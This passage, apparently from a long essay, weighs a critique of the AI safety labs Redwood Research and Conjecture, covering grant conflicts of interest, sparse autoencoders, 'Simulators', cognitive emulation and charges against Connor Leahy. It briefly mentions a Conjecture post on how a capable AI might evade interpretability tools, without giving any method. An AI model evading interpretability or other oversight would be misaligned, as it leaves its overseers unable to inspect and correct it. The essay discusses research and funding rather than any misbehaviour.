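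Omega wrote that poorly controlled conflicts of interest "might be partly responsible" for the size of the grants, but it did not claim to know that any of them had affected a decision. One commenter found the personal relationships "incredibly problematic" and asked who the people were, whether the relationships overlapped with the funding decisions, and whether the grantmakers could have influenced those decisions. The answers matter because a relationship that ended before Redwood existed, or one with somebody who had no say over its grants, would be much less serious.

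Nobody gave a detailed public answer. Thomas's reply did not mention the subject, and Omega's promised follow-up never appeared. Open Philanthropy described the grants briefly and did not explain their size. The investigator it named for the 2021 grants was not its chief executive, who sat on Redwood's board. That is better than having the board member assess the application, but the investigator was still judging an organization that a more senior colleague helped to govern.

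The lack of any mention of personal ties in these descriptions is little evidence that none existed. According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, grantmakers had to report relevant relationships internally before a grant was approved, but since August 2017 Open Philanthropy had generally not published them, to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. It argued that refusing to fund people its staff knew would rule out some of its best opportunities. That is plausible in a small field, but without published disclosures, outsiders could not tell whether Open Philanthropy had handled the conflicts well.

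A commenter defended the board seat as normal and responsible oversight. Investors often join the boards of companies they fund, and many people had blamed FTX's investors for not doing so. Omega promised to discuss this in a separate comment. The executive's warnings about growth partly support the defence, but Thomas did not heed them, so the seat gave Open Philanthropy little control. Unlike an investor, a foundation's employee does not stand to lose money if an organization they help to run does badly, and may find it awkward to stop funding it. The defence does not cover the relationships or the marriage.

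The rent was probably the least important tie. Redwood's income other than donations was only about $76,000 in 2022, so it cannot have earned much from renting out desks that year unless it recorded the rent as donations. The social effect of sharing an office may have mattered more. Grantmakers who ate lunch with Redwood's staff would have known far more about its work than about a university group's, and probably found it harder to be impartial.

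Some evidence suggests that Redwood could attract money without these ties. Its $1,274,000 grant was the largest on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list for the first half of 2022, ahead of one for $908,000. But the five people who advised Tallinn on that round may have shared many of Open Philanthropy's opinions and contacts, and the grant was much smaller than Open Philanthropy's, so it does not show that an impartial funder would have given Redwood $20 million.

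Open Philanthropy later made its advice about boards stricter. A 2025 summary of its conflict of interest policy had no section on non-profit boards, though it gave the example of a grantee's executive who is married to a member of staff. The current *Conflict of Interest Policy*, published under the funder's new name, Coefficient Giving, generally discourages staff from joining boards, especially those of grantees, because a director's duty of loyalty can conflict with their job. It allows board service under certain conditions, but suggests that staff instead attend as observers or give detailed feedback.

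For other conflicts, Coefficient Giving's lawyers can require an independent reviewer or remove a grantmaker from the case. Coefficient Giving does not mention Redwood or explain the change, so there is no reason to think Omega prompted it. But the new advice undercuts the argument that a funder needs a board seat for proper oversight. By then the question no longer applied to Redwood, because Open Philanthropy's chief executive had left its board in November 2023 and a second Open Philanthropy employee, who had joined that year, had left in August 2024.

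### Later grants and Redwood's costs since 2023

Open Philanthropy kept funding Redwood after the critique, but gave it much less than before. Its next general support grant was $5.3 million, probably in 2023, when Redwood received $9.4 million in donations. A later grant of $1.1 million, made through a call for proposals that Open Philanthropy ran in 2025, paid for collaborations with outside researchers.

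Open Philanthropy gave far more to the Constellation office, the subject of Omega's unwritten post. It gave Constellation $3 million in June 2023, and its later grants include two totalling $16.75 million and one of $3.2 million. Together, these grants come to about $23 million, over three times what Redwood received in its two later grants.

Redwood's accounts also changed when it separated from Constellation. It spent $12.6 million in 2023, but GrantExec's *Redwood Research Group Inc* shows that $5.1 million of this was grants to other organizations. Most of the grant money probably went to the new Constellation non-profit, which received a further $680,000 in cash and building improvements in 2024, according to Siviq, a site that publishes non-profits' tax data. Leaving out that transfer, Redwood spent about $2.2 million in 2024, when it had six employees. It received less than $10,000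 in donations that year, so it covered almost all of its spending from savings.

At that rate, two years would cost about $4.5 million, near the bottom of the range that Omega had thought sufficient for Redwood's earlier research. During this period, Redwood developed the work that leading AI companies now draw on. The comparison makes Omega's estimate look somewhat more accurate than it was, because Redwood no longer ran a bootcamp or an office for other organizations, and its leaders had already learned from their expensive mistakes. But it shows that Redwood could do influential research on a far smaller budget than Open Philanthropy first gave it.

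## The quality of Conjecture's research

Omega thought Redwood had produced too little research for its money, but it rated Conjecture's research even lower. It judged that all of Conjecture's public work combined would not meet the standard of a workshop paper. Conjecture's leaders had already written in November 2022 that most of their work had made no meaningful progress on alignment. Three weeks later, Conjecture published a rough report that introduced many safety researchers to a method that soon became one of the most popular in interpretability. Neither Omega nor Conjecture's leaders took much account of this work in their assessments.

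### The main publications

Conjecture's best-known post was "Simulators", by two people who shared the pseudonym janus. It starts from the fact that a language model learns to continue any kind of text, so it can play any character the text calls for. Given the opening of a play about a judge and a thief, the model writes both characters' lines without sharing the aims of either. janus called the model a simulator and the characters simulacra. On this view, safety researchers should usually ask which characters a prompt brings out and how they behave, rather than what the model itself wants.

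The "polytope lens", by Sid Black, Lee Sharkey and others, addressed an interpretability problem called polysemanticity. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so studying neurons one at a time explains little. In a common type of network, each neuron is either off or passing on a signal, and the boundary between the two states divides the possible inputs. Two neurons can divide them into four regions, and a whole network divides them into a vast number of flat-sided regions, or polytopes. Within one region the same neurons are always on, so the network performs a single linear calculation. Black, Sharkey and their colleagues suggested that these regions might be a better basic unit than neurons, and found less mixing of meanings when they used them.

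In a third line of work, Conjecture's researchers studied weight matrices, the tables of numbers that a network uses to transform its inputs. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, rewrites such a matrix as a sum of simple operations, ranked by strength. Each operation detects one pattern in the input and writes one pattern to the output in response. When the researchers listed the words that each pattern most favoured, many of the lists had a recognizable theme.

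Conjecture also published essays on why alignment is hard and a discussion of how a capable AI might evade interpretability tools. From late November 2022 it published technical posts more often. The forum listing *Conjecture (org)* shows one on whether language models search through options, followed three days later by one on LayerNorm, a standard network component. The sparse autoencoder report came out in mid-December.

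### How a sparse autoencoder works

*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, 2022) tried a different approach to polysemanticity. Anthropic's researchers had recently argued that networks probably store more features (meaningful properties of the input) than they have neurons, which they called superposition. A network can do this by giving each feature a direction, a particular pattern across many neurons. These patterns overlap, but they interfere little with each other because only a few features are active at once.

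The guide *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* (2023) gives the example of a model whose internal state is 2 parts "royal", 0.5 parts "male" and 3 parts "young", which a reader could interpret as the model thinking of a prince. The difficulty is to find such a recipe when the features outnumber the neurons. Suppose a model has two neurons and three features with these directions:

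- royal: (1, 0)
- male: (0, 1)
- young: (0.6, 0.8)

If the neurons' values are (3, 4), the recipe could be 3 parts royal and 4 parts male, or it could be 5 parts young. Both add up exactly, so algebra alone cannot settle the question. If active features are rare, though, the recipe with one feature is the better guess. A sparse autoencoder applies this preference to millions of examples, and has to learn the directions at the same time:

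1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations.
2. Feed each set of activations to a small second network, which has one unit for each candidate feature. Each unit gives an amount, zero or more, of its feature.
3. Multiply each candidate's direction by its amount, and add the results to rebuild the original activations.
4. Train the second network to keep this total as low as possible:

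   loss = (rebuilding error)² + α × (sum of the amounts)

5. Treat the directions it has learned as the model's features, and look at the text that activates each one to work out what it means.

In the example, both recipes have a rebuilding error of zero, but training favours the young recipe because its penalty is 5α, compared with 7α for the royal-and-male recipe. The researchers fixed the length of every direction at 1, since otherwise the network could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the amounts smaller. The value of α has to be chosen carefully, because too low a value leaves too many units active at once and too high a value makes the network switch off necessary features.

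Sharkey, Braun and Millidge first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They chose 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and mixed about five of them at a time. For each true direction, they found the most similar direction the autoencoder had learned, then averaged these similarities. The autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely over a wide range of settings, even with up to eight times as many units as true directions. This surprised the team, who had thought the autoencoder might rebuild the data well using the wrong directions.

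The results on a real language model were much weaker. The team trained a small model, with 31 million parameters, and looked for indirect signs that the autoencoder had found the right features. The signs differed so much from those in the artificial data that the team could not tell whether it had. One sign suggested that the model had more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions. If that was right, applying the method to a large model might take more computation than training the model. The researchers asked readers to take this result "with a very heavy pinch of salt". In April 2023, *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* described a closer match with the artificial data, but for a tiny model.

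### The turn to cognitive emulation

By then Conjecture had a new main project, cognitive emulation, which it outlined briefly in February 2023. An AI system built this way would, for example, play chess well because it reasoned about the game as a strong human player does. Developers would assemble it from parts that each carry out a recognizable step of the reasoning. A part could be a neural network or an ordinary program, and developers would not need to simulate a brain.

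The outline uses "Magic" to mean computation that works without anyone knowing why, which covers most of modern machine learning. Conjecture wanted to use as little of it as possible and to record where it remained. It compared this to the programming language Rust, which makes programmers label any code that lacks the usual safety guarantees. If developers understood their system well enough, they could predict the limits of its abilities and keep those abilities within the human range. The test was whether such systems could replace the people in any organization or procedure without drastically changing how it works. Conjecture hoped to use them to speed up research on aligning more powerful AI.

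Conjecture admitted its approach would be slower than building powerful black boxes and would not stop a malicious user. It claimed no credit for the ideas, which resembled earlier proposals by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, the research group Ought and others. It said it would share few technical details because most other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. It did not explain how to build the parts, which human abilities to start with, or what experiment would show the plan was working.

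Readers asked about these gaps. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum, questioned Conjecture's statement that people have a lot of experience building safe and beneficial human-level systems. He pointed out that human-run companies were racing to build dangerous AI, as Conjecture itself said. He also thought that making systems as safe as humans, and for the same reasons, would require knowing why humans are safe when they are, which seemed difficult. Another group of readers posted a long list of questions, including a request for an example experiment. *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation* also noted that the proposal contained no technical details or plans.

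One reader of *Cognitive Emulation*, the forum version of the outline, wrote that it "massively reduces" the value they expected from Conjecture. They argued that a small group is most useful when it makes things others can use, such as Conjecture's work on interpretability and simulators, and that cognitive emulation would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Another reader argued that, since nobody knew how to solve alignment, a proposal that was really different from the others and not obviously bad was worth having.

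Omega called the plan "incredibly ambitious" and doubted it was feasible. It said the plan was hard to evaluate without more detail, and that Conjecture had not answered the questions in the comments. Omega suggested that Conjecture publish whatever was safe and show the rest to a few trusted researchers. The request was reasonable because the outline gave readers a goal and some principles but too little information to estimate the chance of success. The secrecy followed from Conjecture's infohazard policy and might have been justified if the plan worked, but it also meant nobody outside Conjecture could find mistakes in the method.

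### Omega's verdict and Conjecture's own

Omega said Conjecture often published isolated observations without building on them or testing them in other settings. It complained that the posts did not make their assumptions clear or state how confident the writers were, and that what evidence they offered appeared cherry-picked. Omega also had the impression from private conversations that Conjecture's staff were often very confident on weak evidence.

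Omega discussed only three works in detail: "Simulators", the polytope lens and the infohazard policy. It chose them because they had excited Conjecture's leaders in the third quarter of 2022. Conjecture had reviewed the same works that November in *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work* (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022).

| | Omega, June 2023 | Conjecture, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
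| "Simulators" | A helpful framing, but not very new, with bold claims it did not support | Popular, but of little help to experienced researchers, and it took too many months |
| Polytope lens | Exploratory, with limited evidence and unclear hypotheses | A new perspective whose practical utility was "negligible" so far |
| Infohazard policy | Fairly standard, and no evidence of research ability | No other organization had publicly committed to a similar one |
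| Writing | Many posts were hard to understand and evaluate | Too much effort went into "legibility and polish" |
| Threshold for publishing | Too low | Too high |
| Main remedy | Testable theories, internal review and experienced mentors | Faster research and faster publication |

Omega and Conjecture agree that Conjecture's early work had achieved little. Conjecture's retrospective is in some ways harsher than Omega's critique, because Conjecture judged the work by whether it helped to solve alignment, while Omega judged it by the standards of a research field. In its 2023 letter to Omega, Conjecture repeated that its "research output has been weak" and said it had already admitted this publicly.

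Conjecture and Omega disagree more about the cause. Conjecture thought it had polished its posts too much, partly to impress funders and partly for fear of embarrassment. Omega found many of the same posts difficult to follow. Both could be right, since a team can spend months revising a post without making clear what would prove it wrong. But their remedies conflict. Conjecture promised to publish "much more imperfect, sometimes even stupid, stuff more often", while Omega wanted it to check its work more carefully before releasing it. Neel Nanda, commenting on the retrospective, strongly agreed with Conjecture that researchers should share more short, unfinished experiments. He thought groups outside universities were well placed to do so because their staff had less need for formal publications.

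Omega's more specific accusations are weaker than its overall verdict. It gave no example of cherry-picked evidence. Its main example of overconfidence was a claim it placed near the end of "Simulators", that an AI system playing a superintelligent character would simply be superintelligent. A commenter replied that the post doesn't make this claim at the end or anywhere else, but Omega kept the example in its revised text. The complaint about unstated confidence also does not fit the sparse autoencoder report, which calls its results "preliminary and incomplete" in the opening summary and repeats the warning throughout.

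Other readers were divided. One called the simulator theory the most important conceptual breakthrough of 2022. Another, who had known some of the founders since their time at EleutherAI, shared some of Omega's frustration. He thought only a few posts, including the ones on polytopes and on evading interpretability, were as good as he had expected from the team. He also thought the core of the simulator theory predated Conjecture, and that another year of work had not brought it to a sufficient technical standard.

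### Whether early results count against a search for hits

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher with a background in machine learning, objected to judging Conjecture by its output at all. He said he had no personal stake in defending the company, though he knew people there and had co-founded Apollo Research, a new safety organization, with Sharkey and others. He understood Conjecture to be pursuing hits-based research. After its slow start on polytopes, it had begun a new short project about every two weeks, written up the results and moved on unless they were very promising. He argued that complaining about such a group's early failures would push researchers towards safe, incremental work and turn alignment into "academia 2.0".

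Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind was not persuaded. He asked whether funders would have to support "some random person" who said they were taking a hits-based approach. He thought a defender of Conjecture should give specific reasons to expect a hit from this team, which Omega could then discuss. Calling a strategy hits-based explains why failures should be expected, but it does not distinguish a group that is likely to succeed eventually from one that is not.

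Hobbhahn answered that funders should judge the process that produces the results. Process and results converge in the long run, he wrote, but can differ a lot early on. He gave the example of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Paul Christiano led a small team working on theory. Hobbhahn believed in ARC because its process made sense and might lead to a very important result, though he said a cynic could argue that it had only produced "some nice framings of the problem". He thought Conjecture had reacted sensibly to its early disappointments by working faster, and that for an inexperienced team this mattered more than whether it failed at first. As positive evidence, he said that Conjecture's work on sparse autoencoders and on weight matrices had led several independent researchers he knew to change direction. Shah accepted that factors other than output matter, and was glad to see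 someone making this kind of case.

Suppose, for illustration, that a good research group has a 10% chance of a hit with each project, a poor one has a 2% chance, and a funder thinks a new group is equally likely to be either. After six failures, the probability that the group is good falls from 50% to about 37%. After twenty, it is about 15%. With one hit in the first six projects, it rises to about 77%. So Shah is right that results count from the beginning, but Hobbhahn is also right that a few failures are weak evidence. When Omega wrote about Conjecture, it had finished only a handful of large projects, though it had been operating for more than a year and had raised about $10 million.

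A funder can also learn from how a project failed. Omega said that rigorous negative results would have impressed it, because they save other researchers from repeating failed approaches. This is a good standard for hits-based research, since a careful group can meet it without being lucky. Redwood's causal scrubbing, for example, was useful to Redwood mainly because its results were so discouraging. The polytope work did less well by this standard, because Conjecture could not say how to use it and nobody had shown that it was wrong.

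Omega rejected the comparison with ARC. Before founding ARC, Christiano had helped develop a method for training AI systems from human preferences, and had proposed an influential scheme for using AI systems to help supervise other AI systems. Omega knew of no comparable achievement by Conjecture's staff. A commenter asked whether Beren Millidge, who co-wrote the sparse autoencoder report, counted as a senior technical expert, but others had heard that he had just left Conjecture. Omega also considered ARC's best-known report, on getting an AI to reveal what it knows, clearer and deeper than "Simulators", though it admitted that this was a high standard.

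Omega also argued that ARC's theory team cost less than Conjecture, since by Omega's count it had three people, about a tenth as many. Omega said ARC too would have been a disappointment if it had been ten times larger and had spent close to $10 million. Hobbhahn replied that only about eight people at Conjecture had worked on the published research, and only part of the time, so the team behind it was really two to four times the size of ARC's. He was impressed that three people at Conjecture had produced something like the sparse autoencoder report in two weeks. Omega answered that funders pay for failed research as well as successful research, so the fair comparison was with Conjecture's whole budget.

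Omega has the better argument about cost, since a hits-based strategy is attractive only if the attempts are cheap compared with the value of a success. Omega's earlier advice about Redwood, to make smaller first grants to young organizations, fits Conjecture too. But as Jacob Steinhardt cautioned during the earlier dispute over Redwood's adversarial training, any failed project looks like an obvious mistake afterwards, and a later success likewise does not prove that the original bet was a good one.

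Omega asked Hobbhahn whether he was excited by the independent researchers' current work, and whether they had produced anything Omega should read. He did not answer, but the researchers published a paper three months later.

### What became of sparse autoencoders

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024) applied Conjecture's method to real language models and obtained the results that the first report had lacked. Robert Huben, Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Smith and Aidan Ewart wrote the paper, and Sharkey supervised. The features they found were easier to interpret than those from other methods and had predictable effects on what the model wrote. They also used these features to study the name-choosing task from Redwood's *Interpretability in the Wild*, and could locate the relevant information more precisely than earlier methods had. Cunningham, Ewart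 and colleagues presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023, and the paper appeared at ICLR, a major conference, the next year.

The first report therefore began a line of work that passed the test Omega had chosen, though the later team had to do much of the work. Smith found that Conjecture had mistakenly divided the penalty by the number of units, which weakened the penalty as the autoencoder grew. Conjecture had also not released its code, so the replication *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) had to reproduce the result without it and published a new version that anyone could use. Omega's call for more reproducible research was justified here, even though the finding held up.

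In October 2023, a month after the paper first appeared, Anthropic published its own study of sparse autoencoders. It used a very small language model but far more data, about 8 billion examples against Conjecture's 15 million, and extracted up to 131,000 features. The method spread quickly, and by January 2025 *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) called it a popular tool, citing Conjecture's report alongside the studies by Anthropic and by Huben and colleagues.

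It is harder to say how much of this was due to Conjecture. Neuroscientists and statisticians had been developing sparse coding, the underlying technique, since the 1990s. Anthropic's theory of superposition motivated Conjecture's report, which Anthropic described as an independent response to the theory. But the two groups were in contact. Trenton Bricken, the lead author of Anthropic's study, had commented on a draft of Conjecture's report and later replicated its experiment on artificial data. The report also drew on his earlier work. Conjecture's main contribution was to show publicly that a very simple version of the technique worked on artificial data, which neither its own team nor a couple of other researchers had taken for granted.

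Sharkey later estimated that the report had brought progress forward by between 0.1 and 4 months. The estimate is modest, although he had reason to make a larger one, and it suggests that the field would soon have found the method anyway. But a few months is a good result for a short project by three people. Sharkey thought the outcome partly vindicated Conjecture's policy of publishing "quick, scrappy results", which had drawn criticism he considered undue. He pointed out that some of the benefits took longer to become visible.

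He also wished the team had left out the figure of 100,000 features, because many people had taken it too seriously despite all the warnings that it was uncertain. This regret supports the critics a little.

The method's reputation has since declined. Sharkey himself listed several weaknesses, including that sparse autoencoders probably split features too finely and do not explain how features interact. The penalty also distorts the results. If the true amount of a feature is 2 and α is 1, an output of 1.5 gives the lowest total loss (0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75), while the correct output gives a loss of 2.

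*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* compared trained language models with models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The usual measures of an autoencoder's quality were broadly similar for both, across model sizes and layers. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model learned.

Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results in practical tests. In a benchmark called AxBench, even simple methods were better at steering a model's behaviour. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford page, lists a reply reporting that sparse autoencoders can outperform the simple methods. In a 2025 forum discussion of other disappointing results, one researcher said that many people had hoped to use sparse autoencoders to list everything a model represents, but that they had fallen short of this. He still found them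 useful for partly understanding a model, as clustering is for other kinds of data.

That seems close to the current view. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool. According to AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Sharkey remains best known for his early work on them, but now develops a method that breaks down a network's weights rather than its activations.

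On this evidence, Omega underrated Conjecture's research. It considered causal scrubbing more novel and rigorous than the posts it examined, and Hobbhahn agreed that causal scrubbing had been more influential than the sparse autoencoder report. This was probably true in June 2023, but the report has since become more influential. Few researchers built on causal scrubbing, partly because it was awkward to use, while sparse autoencoders were simple enough for many groups to adopt. Influence is an imperfect measure of quality, since the field may have put too much work into a method with serious flaws. But Omega was advising funders and job applicants about impact, so it is fair to judge its assessment by influence.

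### Simulators and cognitive emulation since 2023

The idea behind "Simulators" has also lasted. A later academic paper used it to argue that alignment researchers should work on the characters a model can produce, and on the agents that may appear when developers train it further. Research on the personas of AI models now often starts from the similar idea that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people from its training text, and its developers then train it to play mostly one character, a helpful assistant. Omega described the post's impact as limited, but seems to have underestimated it.

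Its other criticism holds up better. Omega believed that most researchers working on language models were already thinking along these lines, and wanted janus to turn the idea into testable claims. Conjecture's retrospective also reported that experienced researchers had got little from the post. Hobbhahn thought that writing down what only a few specialists knew was an important contribution, and that most of them had not worked out the details as fully as janus had. The post's lasting value seems to be of this kind, since it gave people a clear way to talk about language models, but janus left the experiments to others.

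Cognitive emulation has had much less influence. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, a later page on its website, describes a way of building products in which developers train language models for specific, predictable tasks, use them sparingly as components, and combine them to automate "real workflows". According to Longterm Wiki, Conjecture published a roadmap in December 2024 for what it now called "Cognitive Software". The plan became more concrete, but it does not seem to have produced a method that other safety researchers use, or a public demonstration that developers can predict the limits of a powerful system. The reader who warned in 2023 that the plan would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful appears to have been right.

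The change of direction also led to the departure of the people behind Conjecture's most influential work. janus had left in late 2022, and the three researchers who wrote the sparse autoencoder report had all gone by early June 2023, shortly before Omega published its critique. Quick interpretability projects had been a good process, but Conjecture had largely given them up. Hobbhahn's argument that funders should look at the process therefore helps Conjecture less than it first seems to. Anyone deciding in mid-2023 whether to fund the company had to judge the remaining team and cognitive emulation, about which Conjecture had published very little.

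## The charges against Conjecture's chief executive

Omega also criticized Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, saying it was concerned about his "character and trustworthiness". It made four charges against him and ranked them by importance. The charges it ranked highest are the ones with the weakest published evidence:

| Charge, in Omega's order of importance | Evidence | Can readers check it? |
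|---|---|---|
| Leahy and Conjecture misrepresented themselves to funders and officials | Confidential sources | No |
| Leahy sped up the AI race through EleutherAI and Stability AI | Public statements, staff ties and Omega's understanding of how Stability recruited | Partly |
| He overstated his replication of GPT-2 in 2019 | His own posts | Yes |
| He kept changing his position on releasing language models | His own posts and his organizations' releases | Yes, except for his motives |

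### The 2019 attempt to replicate GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, whose full version had 1.5 billion parameters. It released smaller versions first and held the full one back, partly because people might use it to produce spam and false news. Leahy was then an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a post of 6 June 2019, he announced that he had replicated the full model. He had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it, and Google had let him use its chips through a research programme. He planned to release the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

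A week later he decided against releasing it. In *Addendum*, a short post published the same day, he also admitted that his model was much weaker than OpenAI's. His code for measuring performance was faulty, and he had used measures whose mathematics he did not understand. He had let training text into the tests, which makes a model look better than it is. His published samples came from a version only about halfway through training. With OpenAI's help he now had reliable scores:

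| Test | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (news articles) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Lower scores are better. A score of 20 means, roughly, that the model was as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. A footnote in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* gives a score of 29.41 on the Wikipedia test for the smallest GPT-2, which has less than a tenth as many parameters as Leahy's model. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2.

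Omega was therefore right that Leahy had overstated his result. Leahy wrote that he had not taken the time to evaluate the model and had assumed that similar hardware and code would give a similar result, so one defender's summary of the episode as a student finding a bug in his code is too generous. But Omega did not mention that Leahy corrected himself within seven days. Leahy had also disclosed one of the flaws in his first post, where he wrote that he hadn't seen much reason to keep training and test text apart. That looks more like inexperience than an attempt to deceive.

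The public deadline was arguably more reckless than the bad measurements, because Leahy then believed his model was as powerful as the one OpenAI was withholding. One LessWrong reader thought at the time that Leahy should have emailed OpenAI privately first. Another replied that the publicity had helped. Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy without it. According to Omega, conversations with Shlegeris and OpenAI helped persuade Leahy to hold the model back.

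A more sceptical reader suspected that once Leahy knew the model had failed, he chose whatever made him feel best about his legacy. Leahy said the failure had tempted him to release the model, since it was now mostly harmless. He called his decision not to release it largely symbolic, a way to show good faith before somebody succeeded.

Two master's students with no experience in language modelling soon published their own version of the full GPT-2 model, *OpenGPT-2*, before OpenAI released the original. OpenAI then released the full model as the last step of its staged plan, and Leahy put his model online a week later, in November 2019.

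Omega accepted that even a partial replica was impressive for an undergraduate, and said it did not want to hold college mistakes against people unfairly. It still saw the episode as a sign of poor attention to detail, and wrote that it had not seen Leahy's behaviour change dramatically. It gave no later example of a false technical claim by him. Without one, a mistake he made as a student and corrected within a week is weak evidence about how he ran a company four years later.

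### EleutherAI and Stability AI

Omega's second-ranked charge was that Leahy had added to the race to build powerful AI because EleutherAI, a community he had helped to build, was "pivotal" in creating Stability AI. EleutherAI was founded in 2020 and planned to release large language models so that more people could do safety research on them. Stability AI is the company behind Stable Diffusion, a model that creates images from written descriptions. According to Fortune (2024), Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, attracted two prestigious investment firms by presenting the company as an open alternative to OpenAI.

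EleutherAI and Stability were close. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 087* introduces EleutherAI's head of engineering as a research engineer whose day job was at Stability. Omega reported that Stability provided much of EleutherAI's computing power, employed some of its key staff for a time, and credited EleutherAI with supporting the first version of Stable Diffusion. Omega also understood that Mostaque had recruited much of his first team from EleutherAI's chat server, but gave no source. It quoted Mostaque as saying in February 2023 that EleutherAI had "basically split into two", with the people working on capabilities going to Stability and Conjecture taking up alignment.

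That remark supports the claim that Stability grew out of EleutherAI, but it also puts Leahy on the other side of the split. Omega did not report that he had helped to set up Stability, raise its money or choose what it released. Its argument rests on the fact that he founded the community from which Stability recruited. Omega also reported that Dan Hendrycks and others had privately warned Leahy and EleutherAI that an open-source collective would be hard to control. Leahy still sat on EleutherAI's board with Mostaque in June 2023.

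He is more directly responsible for what EleutherAI did while he led it. Omega thought the group had produced little meaningful alignment research of its own in that time and had mostly worked on making models more capable. CoreWeave, which supplied the group with computing power, sold a text-generation service that used EleutherAI's models. Omega suspected that the group had done little safety research because it wanted to please such sponsors, though Omega labelled this a conjecture.

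In EleutherAI's favor, outside safety researchers used its models a great deal. Omega cited a well-known paper on locating and editing facts inside a language model, and Jacob Steinhardt's lab, where one of EleutherAI's models was widely used. Redwood's adversarial training project also used an EleutherAI model, GPT-Neo, to write its stories. Omega criticized both Redwood and EleutherAI but did not mention this link when assessing EleutherAI's contribution to safety.

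The harm is harder to measure. No Priors' *How can we make sure that everyone has access to AI?* (2023) credits Stability with fuelling "an explosive developer ecosystem around large image models", which suggests it sped up the use of AI. But Omega conceded that, as far as it knew, Stability had made few algorithmic advances. Omega's main concerns were that another well-funded competitor would intensify the race and that open releases would make any future moratorium harder to enforce.

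One commenter questioned whether more competition speeds up progress. Training a leading model takes a lot of capital, the commenter argued, so extra competitors may spread the available money more thinly, and free models reduce the profits investors can expect. The commenter added that much of the progress in information technology had come from Bell Labs, the research arm of a monopoly. The commenter did not claim to know which effect was stronger, but said Omega had assumed the answer without arguing for it.

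Omega qualified the charge by writing that Conjecture had contributed far less to the race than OpenAI or Anthropic. On the published evidence, Leahy shares responsibility for building an open community with few safeguards, and for the models it released. He is much less responsible for Stability, which Mostaque founded and ran. Omega did not show what Mostaque could not have done without EleutherAI.

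### His changing position on releasing models

Omega's lowest-ranked charge was that Leahy had changed his position on publishing language models more than once, so nobody could be sure that Conjecture would remain secretive. The main steps were:

| Date | What happened | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2019 | Leahy planned to release his full GPT-2 replica, with his training code and two smaller models already online | Openness |
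| 13 June 2019 | He decided to hold back the full model | Caution |
| November 2019 | He released it a week after OpenAI released the original | Openness, with little at stake |
| June 2021 | He argued that releasing large models would help alignment research | Openness |
| February 2022 | EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, to its knowledge the largest general language model of its kind open to the public | Openness |
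| July 2022 | He shared Conjecture's infohazard policy | Secrecy |

Omega dated the release of the code and smaller models to July 2019. By then Leahy had promised to be cautious, so the date makes him look more erratic than he was. His announcement shows that the files were online by 6 June, before anybody had tried to change his mind.

A commenter called this a "pretty poor criticism" that made them trust the rest of the critique less. They argued that people will stop updating their views in public if others hold it against them. Omega answered that it had no objection to people changing their minds, but that Leahy had gone from one extreme to the other without substantial new evidence and "with little in the way of a public explanation". Another commenter thought changing one's mind was good but sounding certain while wavering was bad, and could not tell which Leahy had done.

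The complaint about explanations does not fit Leahy's conduct in 2019. He published a 35-minute essay on his plan to release the model and a nine-minute one on why he had dropped the plan. He had also invited people to persuade him against it and said he would change course if they did.

The complaint fits 2022 better, though Leahy's positions that year are easier to reconcile than Omega suggested. EleutherAI's goal was to match GPT-3, which OpenAI had already built, and GPT-NeoX-20B had about a ninth as many parameters. Someone can consistently support releasing a smaller version of a known system while keeping new discoveries secret, as the infohazard policy was meant to do. The timing supports this reading, since Leahy was already running Conjecture when GPT-NeoX-20B came out.

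Conjecture also hinted at some new evidence in its letter when it described the earlier question as one about small models "pre-Chinchilla". DeepMind showed with its Chinchilla model in March 2022 that training a model of a given size on more text could make it much more capable, which makes releasing small models riskier. Conjecture did not spell out this argument.

Omega found Leahy's arguments for releasing models "plausible" and said the question was still contested. Its more useful criticism was that EleutherAI could have given vetted researchers access first, to show support for norms of careful publication. That was a fault in how EleutherAI released its models, but it does not show that Leahy was unreliable.

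Omega also pointed to his confidence, citing his estimate of a 99% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2100. Its charitable explanation was that he expresses himself more strongly than he feels, and its cynical one was that he believed whatever his surroundings rewarded, first openness at EleutherAI and then secrecy among more cautious people. Nothing in the published evidence favours the cynical explanation, because a person honestly persuaded by new colleagues would have behaved the same way.

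Omega advised treating the infohazard policy as a short-term stance. This was sensible, but only because Conjecture's leaders could change the policy whenever they liked, which was true regardless of Leahy's history. Leahy's general position has since been steady. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

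### What investors and funders heard

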